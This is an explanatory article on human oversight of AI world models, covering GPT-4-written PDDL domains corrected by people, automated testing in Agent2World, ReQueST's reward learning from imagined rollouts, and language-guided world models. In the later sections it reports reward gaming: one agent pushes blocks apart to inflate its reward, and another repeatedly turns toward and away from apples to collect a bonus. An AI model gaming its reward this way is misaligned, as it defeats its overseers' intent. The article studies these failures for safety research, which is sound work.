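# Human oversight of AI systems that build and revise world models

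## What a world model is and where people come in

A world model predicts the next state of an environment, usually from its present state and an action. A robot, a game-playing program or a driving system can use one to predict the result of an action before taking it. Generative AI systems, which produce content such as text, code or video, now write world models as computer programs, learn them as video simulators, and keep them as running records of what an investigation has found. People correct these models, rate their predictions, and decide whether anyone may rely on them.

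*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically one with the authority to influence the system's behavior or its consequences. "Human in the loop" is a narrower term for someone who can change or stop the process before anyone uses its result.

### A rule for what happens next

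A world model is a rule, written p(next state | state, action), that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For a kettle, the state is how much water it holds, how hot the water is, and whether the switch is on. If the action is pressing the switch, a decent model might assign 0.99 to "the water starts to warm" and 0.01 to "nothing happens", because the kettle is sometimes unplugged. The model can then take the predicted state as the new present state, along with another action, and predict the state after that. A sequence of future states made this way is called a rollout.

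The system usually does not know the true state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system has only a history of observations and actions, which it uses to construct an internal state for making predictions. A robot facing a steel kettle, for example, has to infer how much water is inside. A prediction can therefore fail even when the rule is right, because the rule was applied to an incorrect internal state. The paper gives the example of a robot nearing an obstacle hidden behind something else. The internal state no longer includes the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. By then the robot may have no time to stop.

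The idea goes back at least to 1990, when Sutton's Dyna systems, described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, learned a model of a maze and practised on it between real moves. The modern usage owes most to *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game and then trained a player inside the imitation. The term has since spread to at least six kinds of research object, according to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li ranks it among the "most overloaded terms in AI today", as quoted in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026).

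### Logic, video and records

Some world models are explicit, meaning that a person or, increasingly, a language model writes the rule down in logic or code. *Agent2World* (2025) describes the task as turning a plain-language description of an environment into a program that runs, either in Python or in PDDL, a planning language that specifies what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it. For the kettle, the entry for "switch on" would require water and a plugged-in cable, and would list heating as the effect. Once the program exists, it makes predictions without the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the approach, presents this separation as its main appeal, since people can then inspect, replay and verify the program on its own. However, the approach requires an environment that somebody can describe in named quantities such as counts,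 positions and prices, so it suits a warehouse inventory much better than a crowded street.

Learned simulators can model a street. A neural network trains on recordings and then generates video or sensor data showing what would come next. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* describes Google's Project Genie, which turns an image or a snippet of text into a scene the user can walk around in. The rule that produces these predictions is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights, so nobody can read it as they would read a program. People can watch the output instead, but some learned models predict only a compressed internal code and never produce a picture. Wang and colleagues warn that such a code may lose information about hazards or make that information hard to audit.

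The structured store of findings fits the definition only loosely. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents an "AI scientist" of the same name that runs many agents in parallel on data analysis and literature search. After each cycle, the system updates what the paper calls a structured world model with summaries of the results, then queries it to choose the next tasks. Such a store need not contain anything like a transition rule. But a recorded finding that one molecule protects the heart is a prediction about what would happen if someone raised the level of that molecule, and the system consults the store to pick its next action. This raises the same problem for a human overseer, who has to judge a large body of machine-made claims about how some part of the world behaves.

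### Checking the model and checking its outputs

A person can oversee the model itself (the rule) or the outputs that the system draws from it (the rollouts, plans and reports). A good check of one may not be enough to check the other.

Suppose the kettle model leaves out the condition about water, so it predicts that pressing the switch always leads to hot water. Every rollout that starts with a full kettle is then correct, and someone could watch hundreds of them without discovering the fault. Someone reading the written rule might spot the gap in seconds.

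Conversely, a good rule can still produce bad outputs, because small errors accumulate over many steps. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, a 50-step rollout is entirely right with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. At 69 steps, the probability is about half. For 95% of 50-step rollouts to be entirely right, the model must be right about 99.9% of the time at each step. A person checking single steps by eye can hardly tell 99% accuracy from 99.9%.

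The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but often false. If the model makes mistakes only on unplugged kettles, and those kettles stay unplugged for the whole rollout, then 99% of rollouts are right throughout and the rest go wrong at the start. The figure of 0.61 also reflects only whether an error occurs, not how bad it becomes. A learned model uses each prediction, errors included, as input to the next, so the error often grows multiplicatively, as *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) explains. The rate of growth varies a good deal. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models on simple physical scenes and found that one with fairly low short-term error became unstable, its error growing exponentially with rollout length, while the other three changed much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because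 the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

One-step accuracy may not even rank models correctly by how well they plan. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three trained versions of one world model in a toy environment where a dot must move between two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For distant goals, the two most accurate versions left the dot farther from its target than random moves did, and the least accurate version planned best by a wide margin. The test used one small environment and one training seed per model, so the size of the effect means little, but the result does show that the order can flip.

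World models written as explicit code avoid the gradual build-up of errors. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the rules of three small simulated worlds as programs. The accepted programs matched the true worlds exactly in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, whereas a language model that predicted each next state directly completed none of its 24 without an error. (Several of the researchers work for Quome, the company behind the framework being tested.) "Verified" here means that automatic checks establish that the program runs and never breaks certain declared conditions, not that its rules are right. When a weak model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, though none was correct in all its branches. A wrong rule in code also gives the same wrong answer every time, without the drift or flicker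 that can alert a viewer to errors in a learned simulator.

Good outputs can come from a bad model too, as Ha and Schmidhuber found. They trained a network to predict a shooting game from 10,000 recordings of random play. In the game, monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then trained a player entirely inside the network's predictions. When those predictions had little randomness, the player averaged 2,086 inside the model but 193 in the real game, where random moves average 210. The monsters in the model had stopped firing, so anyone who watched only the simulated games would have seen a player that almost never died. A player trained with more randomness scored lower in the model, at 918, but higher in the real game, at 1,092.

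Part of the trouble in such cases is that planners and training procedures select for the places where a model is too optimistic, as Yu and colleagues point out. A person who spot-checks typical rollouts is therefore checking a different sample from the one that will determine what the system does. If a controller was trained on imagined rollouts, repairing the model afterwards does not repair the controller, which may still carry the model's biases even if it never uses the model again.

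### What people do

People get involved at several stages. They may write the model themselves or supply its knowledge by answering questions from an engineer or a language model. In interactive correction, a person points out an error ("it needs water first") and the system revises its world model. People may also score or rank rollouts, which are the futures a model predicts, so that developers can train on the ratings. In review, a person checks a finished model or output for errors. In sign-off, a named person or body decides that others may rely on a model or output for a stated use. Monitoring in use means watching the system while it runs and stepping in when events differ from its predictions.

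These jobs carry very different powers, which the word "oversight" tends to obscure. Someone who corrects a rule changes the model directly. A rater changes it only if the model learns in training what the rating was about, and a reviewer changes nothing until someone acts on the review.

### Four questions for each case

It helps to compare such arrangements by what the person sees, what they can change, how soon the truth becomes known, and how much there is to check. The first two correspond to epistemic access and causal power, which Sterz and colleagues set as conditions for effective oversight.

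Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. This knowledge can be incomplete, but it has to include whatever the decision depends on. A realistic video may not provide much of it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, observes that a plausible predicted future does not show that the model responds faithfully to actions or that its predictions are useful for decisions. For example, a person looking at a convincing picture of a steaming kettle can't tell whether the model would have predicted the same steam with the switch off.

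Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a process that ignores the person's input by default. The lack of a real choice also seems to affect how people see their own role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

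How soon a mistake is discovered determines whether anyone can learn from it. A person who approves a wrong prediction about a kettle finds out within a minute. But a wrong claim about the cause of a disease may go undetected for years, and by then the reviewer has approved many more claims on the same mistaken grounds. When feedback is that slow, a record of approvals with no known errors is weak evidence that the approvals were right.

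With four possible actions at each step, there are about 10^30 different sequences of 50 actions, so people can check only a tiny fraction of a model's possible predictions. If the model is code, the rules that produce those predictions may fit on a few pages. That is a strong reason to read the model where it is readable, though a long program full of exceptions can also be too hard to understand.

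The load matters more because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Researchers can measure this bias by having people judge a case, showing them a system's wrong answer, and counting how often they abandon a correct judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%. The bias occurs even when people have only one task, though researchers long attributed it to having several at once. Difficulty verifying the output may contribute. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, make the opposite error and override correct outputs. An overseer who changes many predictions may be making them worse, and the only way to find out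 is to compare the predictions with what happened.

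## Correcting planning models written by a language model

When a world model consists of written rules, a person can correct a wrong prediction by fixing the rule that produced it. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues tried this in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), using rules written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Papers on later systems still cite their work as the example of human correction.

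The usual method in 2023 was to ask a language model for a plan directly and have a person correct the bad steps. Guan and colleagues argued that such planners repeat a mistake in slightly different situations, so the person has to repeat the correction. They proposed correcting the planning model's rules once and then giving them to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions and never breaks the rules it is given.

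### One action in PDDL

PDDL, the planning language in which GPT-4 wrote its rules, treats a state as a set of true facts, such as "the banana is in the blender". An action's requirements are its preconditions, and its effects add facts to the state or delete them. Here is a simplified version of an action from the paper, in which a household robot mashes food:

```
(:action mash
  :parameters (?f - food ?b - blender)
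  :precondition (and (in ?f ?b) (sliced ?f))
  :effect (mashed ?f))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders that the planner fills with particular objects. If the preconditions hold in state s, the next state is s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add, meaning s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Mashing a sliced banana here adds one fact and deletes none.

An action changes only what its definition mentions. This keeps the rules short, but it also means the model predicts that anything left out will stay the same. The action above has no line about whether the robot can still pick up the banana, so the model predicts that it can.

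### From description to corrected model

GPT-4 wrote one action at a time. Each prompt contained a description of the world and of the action, two examples from a simple world of stacked blocks, and a list of predicates, which are templates for facts ("object x is in receptacle y"). The list started empty. GPT-4 added the predicates it needed, each with a definition in English, and could reuse them in later actions. The researchers then repeated the process with the full list, because an early action may need a predicate that was added only later. For instance, GPT-4 may not add a predicate for whether a cupboard is shut until it writes the action for opening one.

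Scripts and a program called a validator caught errors of form, such as an unknown object type, and sent GPT-4 a message without involving anyone. Errors of meaning needed a person. For them, the system puts the preconditions and effects into English, using the definitions that GPT-4 wrote for its predicates. The person names an error in English, and GPT-4 continues the same conversation and rewrites the action. (A learned simulator has no such line to rewrite, so changing one through language takes other means.)

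A reviewer can give useful feedback without knowing PDDL. GPT-4's rule for flying let a plane travel between any two locations in different cities. The reviewer objected that planes can land only at airports, and GPT-4 added an "airport" predicate and required both the origin and the destination to be airports. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same objection, required only the destination to be an airport.

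### What the experts found

The test covered 41 actions in three domains: 22 for a one-armed household robot, 6 for moving packages by truck and plane, and 13 for changing a car tyre. Graduate students with expertise in PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's work, 53 of them in the household domain, and more than 350 in GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Only three of GPT-4's errors were syntax errors, not counting simpler mistakes that the scripts had already caught. The other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in repair work, where language models fix syntax well but errors of meaning less reliably.

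Some of the factual errors arose because GPT-4 did not reliably account for how actions affect one another. For example, its rule for picking up an object ignored anything stacked on top, even though GPT-4 had predicates for stacking.

GPT-4 fixed all 56 errors once someone had pointed them out, which took 59 messages. One of the three extra messages repeated an earlier objection. The other two addressed new errors that GPT-4 had introduced during repairs, so a reviewer also has to reread each action after GPT-4 edits it.

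The researchers then set 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks. GPT-4 translated each instruction into a formal goal, and three methods tried to reach it:

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with automatic objections based on the corrected model | 48% | 33% |
| Classical planner using the corrected model | 95% | 100% |

(The 95% must be an average or a loose rounding, since 26 of 27 would be 96%.) The middle method allowed up to eight rounds of objections per task, but GPT-4 often got stuck repeating the same plan.

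This is strong evidence that a language model can be more useful for writing rules than for planning, but weaker evidence that the rules were right. As far as the paper reports, a plan counted as valid if it worked in the corrected model, so an error that the experts missed would not have lowered these scores. The tests also assumed that the robot knew the true starting state, which a real robot has to infer.

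### A missing effect at work

One message to GPT-4 read, "there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed." To see what this correction changes, suppose a sliced banana is in the blender on the kitchen counter, a plate is on the dining table, and the user wants mashed banana on the plate.

| Step | Faulty model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mash the banana | Works; the banana is still pickupable | Works; the banana is no longer pickupable |
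| 2. Pick up the banana | Works | Fails, because the object must be pickupable |
| 3. Go to the dining table | Works | |
| 4. Put the banana on the plate | Works; the goal is reached | |

The planner makes no mistake in either case, since the four steps follow from the faulty rules. With the corrected rules, it needs a different plan. The household domain has an action for transferring food between two receptacles on the same surface, so the robot can mash the banana, fetch the plate from the table, set it down beside the blender and tip the banana onto it. That takes six steps, including the walk to the table and back.

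The fault would be easy to miss by checking only the plans. If the plate had been next to the blender from the start, tipping would have taken two steps and picking up by hand three, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would have produced a good one from the faulty model. A person reading the model could find the error before any task came up, but only by noticing that a line was missing.

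### Correcting the model or correcting each plan

Guan and colleagues argue that correcting a model takes no more mental effort than correcting a plan, because anyone checking a plan has to keep the same causes and effects in mind. They add that correcting the model saves the person from having to give similar feedback again. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of time or effort.

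Its figures allow a rough estimate of when correcting the model starts to need fewer messages than correcting each failed plan. The household model had 51 factual errors, which took about one message each to fix, and GPT-4 alone failed on 85% of household tasks. If a person could repair every failed plan with one message, the two approaches would need the same number of messages after 51 / 0.85 = 60 tasks. In logistics, where the model had two errors and GPT-4 alone produced no successful plans, they would break even after two tasks. One message per plan is optimistic, because even eight automatic messages often failed to repair one, so the break-even point for household tasks is probably earlier. But the number of messages is a poor measure of work. Someone has to read all 22 household actions closely to find the 51 errors, and an action that no task uses takes as much work to check as any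 other.

So the saving depends on how often the model is reused. A household robot might complete 60 tasks in a week or two, but a family planning a single house move would do better to correct the plan rather than the model.

Even when a domain model is heavily reused, users must specify a goal for each task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) points out that this step remains the bottleneck, while an expert is needed mainly to build and maintain the model. In the 2023 experiment, mistakes in translating goals caused all of the classical planner's failures.

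A correct model can also permit plans that nobody wants. The classical planner sometimes had the robot put an unused knife on a toaster, which broke no rule. The predicates also couldn't express some requests about order, such as bringing a fork before a plate. GPT-4's plans followed all the ordering requests, even when they failed in other ways. Somebody would still have to check plans for problems like these or add the preferences to the model.

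Planning directly with a language model has improved as well. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses a simulator to find the first invalid action in each failed practice plan, then adds a correction to the prompt for later plans. The corrections accumulate, much as they do in a planning model. But the language model can still produce plans that violate them, whereas a classical planner only produces plans that satisfy the preconditions in its model.

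The most serious objection to correcting the model once is that an error missed in a rule can affect every plan that uses the rule, whereas an error missed in a plan affects only that plan. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each of 56 errors, independently, the chance of catching them all is 0.95^56, or about 6%, and on average about three errors remain. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that people may certify a wrong model by accident. They also do not expect a first reading to catch everything, since users may become aware of a constraint only when they see a plan that violates it.

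In practice, people would correct the model first, look at some of the plans it produces, and go back to the model when a plan looks wrong. They would still have to look at plans, but what they learn from one applies to the rest.

### Replacing the person with tests

*Agent2World*, from December 2025, removes the human reviewer. One agent searches the web for details missing from the task description, and a second writes the world model. Two others test it. One writes unit tests, short programs that check whether each function behaves as it should, and the other tries out actions in the modeled world. The agent that wrote the model then uses their reports to revise it over two or three rounds. This paper also defends the extra computing, calling it an "upfront investment" that happens once per model.

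With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the system wrote valid PDDL for 93% of 103 domains, compared with 46% for a single attempt without tests. Its average F1 score, which measures how closely the parts of each planning model match a reference version, was 75 out of 100, compared with 39 for the single attempt. The system scored lowest on preconditions (64) and effects (68), the same parts where the human reviewers had found most of GPT-4's errors.

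The system also wrote Python programs for 18 simulated control tasks. On a scale where 0 means acting at random and 1 means planning with the true environment, planners using these programs scored 0.48, against 0.26 for programs from a single attempt. Without the unit tester the score fell to 0.24, so much of the improvement depends on the tests. On a third benchmark, which consists of 32 text games, 90% of the games ran without errors but only 15% were winnable.

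The control tasks show how much can remain wrong after testing. The accuracy score gives a third of a point each for predicting the next state, the reward, and whether the episode has ended, so a program that got only the last right would score 0.33. On tasks with continuous actions, such as applying a force to a joint, *Agent2World* scored 0.36. Yet a manual error analysis after the final round lists wrong dynamics in only two of the 18 programs. The scoring counts tiny numerical deviations as errors, which may explain part of the difference, but the analysis probably also missed real faults.

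A more basic limit is that the testers and the developer share their sources. Both work from the same task description, the unit tester also receives the research agent's report, and one language model plays all the roles. If the description leaves out that mashed food can't be picked up, the developer may omit the effect and the testers may never check for it. A web search can supply common knowledge, but it won't reveal that a particular warehouse bans forklifts from aisle nine. In one example, the research agent lists its assumptions and risks, including behaviour it inferred from the documentation. The list goes to the other agents, but a person who knew the environment could probably settle several of its items in a minute.

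Other work automates the feedback. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) searches through possible feedback messages for those that lead to better models, and reports significant gains over models generated without feedback. But scoring the results requires a correct domain for comparison, which someone modelling a new warehouse would not have.

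### Who can find the errors

The 2023 study showed that GPT-4 can act on a correction written in English. Its reviewers were graduate students who knew PDDL, so it did not test whether lay users can find errors in the English version. Translation removes the brackets and symbols, but an effect missing from the code is also missing from the English. The English also relies on GPT-4's own definitions of its predicates, so a misleading definition would mislead the reader.

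Even people with technical training find the task laborious. *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2025) describes a small exercise in which graduate students in AI and robotics worked with an AI agent on a PDDL model of a block-building robot. The agent's code passed basic validation but often lacked proper preconditions or misused the predicate that defines which height comes directly after another, which is needed to stop the robot from climbing more than one block at a time. More structured prompts with examples helped. Students who wrote the model by hand and used the agent to check the grammar got logically complete files, though these took several rounds to pass validation. The paper gives no error counts or times, so we can't tell which approach was better.

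Recent user studies come close to this question but do not answer it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that turns a user's requirements into formal rules, translates the rules back into English and asks the user whether they are accurate. A program then checks the language model's plan against the approved rules. In a study with 12 people, the system improved perceived quality, usability and satisfaction. But these rules state what the user wants from a plan, such as never leaving two quarrelling relatives alone together. Users know best what they want, but they may be poor judges of the effects of actions, such as what a blender does to a banana. Perceived quality is also weak evidence of how many mistranslations people would catch. *U-Define* (2026) had six professionals enter hard and soft constraints for planning tasks from their own work, and also measured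 how well they thought the system performed.

Other studies ask people to work with plans. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 online participants used explanations to look for better plans, with a bonus that depended on the quality of the plan they reached. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compares people's trust in plans from a classical planner and from a language model, and lets users ask the language model to refine its plan. A direct test would be to plant known faults in a generated planning model, show people the English version, and count how many faults they find. None of these studies was designed to do that. The broader evidence on whether people can check formal statements comes from other kinds of task.

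People who overlook a missing rule may still recognise a bad plan, so another option is to let them correct the model through examples. When the planner finds no plan, Guan and colleagues suggest asking the user for one that should work, then finding the first step that the model forbids. For example, GPT-4's rule for slicing required the food to be on a cutting board and directly on the furniture at the same time. A user's plan for slicing an orange would expose the problem at the slicing step.

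Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested how well example plans guide the repair of planning models. They used 12 planning domains with randomly added or removed preconditions and effects, along with some plans that should work and others that should fail. A conventional repair program satisfied every example, as its design guarantees, but on average it found only 41% of the intended repairs. It looks for the smallest set of changes that fits the examples, which can differ from the true correction. Passing all of a user's examples is therefore weak evidence that the model's rules are right.

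Language models did better at recovering the intended rules because they could guess an action's purpose from names. The best reached an F1 score of 0.87 without being given the examples, compared with 0.49 for the conventional program. But its repairs satisfied only 82% of the examples, and the best result by any language model that was given them was 92%. The researchers also left out one domain whose names are deliberately misleading. Real planning models can have misleading names by accident, and a language model may then make a confident but wrong guess that only someone who knows the environment would notice.

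## Judging imagined behaviour before an agent acts

A person can watch the futures a learned simulator predicts and judge which are acceptable, even though the simulator, unlike a planning model, has no written rules to correct. This is especially useful for dangerous mistakes. An agent that learns by trial and error has to drive off a cliff to learn not to, but a person can reject that behaviour when it is only predicted. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give two milder examples of mistakes an agent should not have to make in reality: driving a robot into a ditch and sending the boss an embarrassing email.

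### How ReQueST works

Their method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed it for an agent that starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor which states are unsafe. It has six steps:

1. Train a world model on existing recordings of behaviour in the environment, along with a generative model of starting situations.
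2. Use the two models to make up rollouts.
3. Ask a person to label what happens in each rollout as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how the person would judge any given state.
5. Use the reward model to choose more rollouts worth asking about, and repeat from step 3.
6. Let the agent act in the real environment, using the world model to predict and the reward model to choose.

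The fifth step matters because most random rollouts are dull. An agent steering at random might spend an hour without coming near anything good or dangerous. ReQueST instead searches for a rollout τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the person's answer would be, p is the probability that the world model gives the rollout, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too low, the person sees informative nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the track. If it is too high, the rollouts are believable but teach the reward model little.

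ReQueST has four versions of J, each suited to a different kind of error in the reward model:

- Highest predicted reward. These are the behaviours the agent would currently choose. If the reward model has somehow come to favour spinning on the grass beside a race track, spinning will turn up here, and the person can reject it before any real car does it.
- Lowest predicted reward. Some of these rollouts show harmless behaviour that the reward model wrongly treats as dangerous. Others show real dangers, which random behaviour may rarely reach and which the reward model needs to see.
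- Greatest disagreement. ReQueST trains several reward networks on the same labels and looks for rollouts that they score differently. These are the cases that the existing labels leave unsettled.
- Greatest novelty. Networks trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake, and then their agreement hides it. Searching for rollouts unlike any that the person has already labelled can uncover such mistakes, because it does not depend on the networks' predictions.

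In the 2019 tests, a program that knew the true rewards took the place of a human user in a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game. ReQueST's reward model learned to detect unsafe states, and it transferred better than those of earlier methods when the test episodes started in different kinds of states from the training episodes. When both started in the same kinds of states, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse.

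### Apples, cliffs and paid contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues replaced the simulated user with paid contractors and moved to a 3D arena, which the agent sees in the first person at 96 by 72 pixels. The agent has to eat three apples. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

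Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena by keyboard, with instructions to go everywhere and not to fall. The researchers trained the simulator on the resulting 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames. Judging the rollouts took far less time. One contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips of random behaviour, and then one contractor spent two hours on 200 clips that the system had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward. The study did not use the disagreement and novelty criteria. Each clip was 50 frames long, less than a second of movement. Under each clip, the contractor used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale if the agent got too close to the edge.

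The finished agent imagines 128 random sequences of 100 actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first 50 actions and then plans again. On average it ate two of the three apples. A standard agent that learned by trial and error from the true score ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its test episodes.

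The ReQueST agent had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the trial-and-error agent, depending on the size of the arena. All the falls during its training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings of these falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before, so the simulator did not need examples of falling. The contractors marked closeness to the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to keep away from it.

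That only works if there are warning signs before a state becomes unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous, so there is hardly any "nearly dropped" state for a person to mark. The method also assumes that people recognise an unsafe state when they see one. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems that interfere with their own rewards in subtle ways.

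A second version of the arena tested a crude form of such interference. The distance between two red blocks determined the trial-and-error agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and it hardly did the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its rewards came from contractors' drawings and the contractors had marked touching the blocks as bad.

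The richer form of feedback also mattered. With only the three labels from 2019, the agent could barely eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. With the curves, it could also learn whenever an apple was in view.

### Correct judgments of wrong predictions

The contractors judged pictures from the simulator that were often wrong. Apples flickered in and out of existence as the agent moved, and long rollouts sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the simulator could generate blocks in arbitrary places. The researchers avoided this by starting the agent where it would see the blocks.

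Contractors were instructed to draw a zero if a video was too blurry to follow. If an apple vanished as the agent approached it, they were to drop to zero, and if it came back, to treat it as a fresh apple. These rules are sensible for judging the picture, but they can give the wrong score when a fault hides a danger. If the blur covers the edge of the platform, the correct score is the lowest on the scale, yet a contractor who follows the instructions gives the clip the same score as a view of a blank wall, and the reward model learns that the view is harmless.

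A sharp picture can also cause trouble if it is wrong. Suppose the simulator predicts solid floor where there is really a drop. The contractor sees the agent cross the floor towards an apple and approves. The reward model learns nothing false from this, because crossing a floor towards an apple is good. But when the agent later plans with the same simulator, the simulator again predicts floor there, so even a perfect reward model would not penalise the route, and the agent walks off the edge. More labels would not help, because the contractor sees only the simulator's version of the arena. The realism term in ReQueST's search doesn't help either, since p(τ) is the simulator's own estimate of what is likely.

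Rahtz and colleagues report that the simulator's poor fidelity harmed both the human feedback and the agent's performance. They suspect that it was the main cause of the reward model's mistakes, but they are not certain, because people also find it hard to score distances consistently. In principle, someone could check a finished agent by watching it in the simulator before releasing it, but the researchers say that their simulators did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough for this. They chose the reward model's settings by testing the resulting agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge a real-world project could not do.

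Some failures came from the reward rather than the simulator. The contractors' curves gave reward for being close to an apple, so an agent following them would walk up to one and stay there. To make the agent eat apples, the researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, then looking back and repeating this. An apple that flickered out of view at close range could presumably have triggered the bonus too.

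Video generation has improved since 2022, so a modern version of the experiment would have much clearer pictures, which would make the contractors' job easier and probably remove many of the errors. But the contractors could tell from blur that a prediction was unreliable, and they would lose that clue if the model generated a sharp picture of a floor that isn't there.

### Correcting a simulator by describing the world

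The labels in ReQueST change the agent's reward model but not its predictions of what will happen next. A contractor who somehow knew that the floor was missing would have had no way to correct the simulator. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents a learned model that accepts this kind of correction. It predicts the next state from the history and a written description of the environment, so changing the description changes the predictions.

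As with a planning model, one correction to a world model can improve performance on many tasks. If someone corrects a robot's world model to show that the floor is slippery, the robot can take more care with every object in the room.

The researchers tested the idea on MESSENGER, a game played on a 10 by 10 grid. The player earns half a point for collecting a message and another point for delivering it to a goal, while avoiding an enemy. If the player touches the enemy or reaches the goal without the message, the player loses a point and the game ends. Any of 12 characters and objects, such as a mage, an airplane or an orb, can be the message, the goal or the enemy, and each one chases the player, flees or stays still. A short manual describes the three in play, using different words for the same thing, such as "plane", "jet" or "airliner". The researchers trained the model on about 100,000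 recorded games with their manuals, and it had to learn from the recordings what the descriptions meant.

The tests measured whether the model would follow a new manual when it conflicted with patterns learned in training. In the easy setting, three familiar characters appeared together for the first time, each behaving as it had before. In the medium setting, the trio was familiar, but every character had a new role, a new way of moving, or both. The hard setting combined a new trio with new behaviour. In one hard game, the whale chased the player and carried the message. A model that did not use the manual treated the whale as an enemy and predicted that touching it would end the game.

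Zhang and colleagues built a model that finds the sentence describing each character, then takes the character's role and movement from it. They compared it with a model that had no manual, a standard transformer (the usual architecture for language models) and a version of their own model given an error-free parse of the manual. The table gives the share of predicted rewards and penalties that were correct, then the average score that agents trained inside each model earned in the real game, out of a possible 1.5.

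| World model | Correct predictions, easy | Correct predictions, hard | Agent's score, easy | Agent's score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 39% | 15% | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Standard transformer | 68% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 88% | 70% | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Manual parsed without errors | 93% | 77% | 1.04 | 0.91 |

Another version used the May 2023 version of ChatGPT to match the sentences to the characters. It did worse than the researchers' own model, partly because ChatGPT matched all three characters correctly in only about 90% of games. A current language model would probably do better.

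The agents' scores come from a simulated discussion of plans. An agent arrives in an unfamiliar game and is not allowed to act. It imagines playing, presents the imagined game to a supervisor as a plan, and revises the plan after feedback. The supervisor can say which actions would have been better or describe the environment to change the agent's world model. In the experiment, no person reviewed the plans. The game's manual, supplied once at the start, served as the description, and a program or a trained player suggested the actions.

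According to the paper's introduction, the agent's average reward in the hardest setting was three to four times that of an agent without language. That ratio makes little sense because the agent without language scored below zero. The gain is better described as 0.83 points out of a maximum score of 1.5, which is still large. The gain was smaller with a weaker adviser. When a mediocre player supplied the example games, the agent's average score in the hardest setting was 0.13, with a margin of error of 0.19, so it may have been no better than zero.

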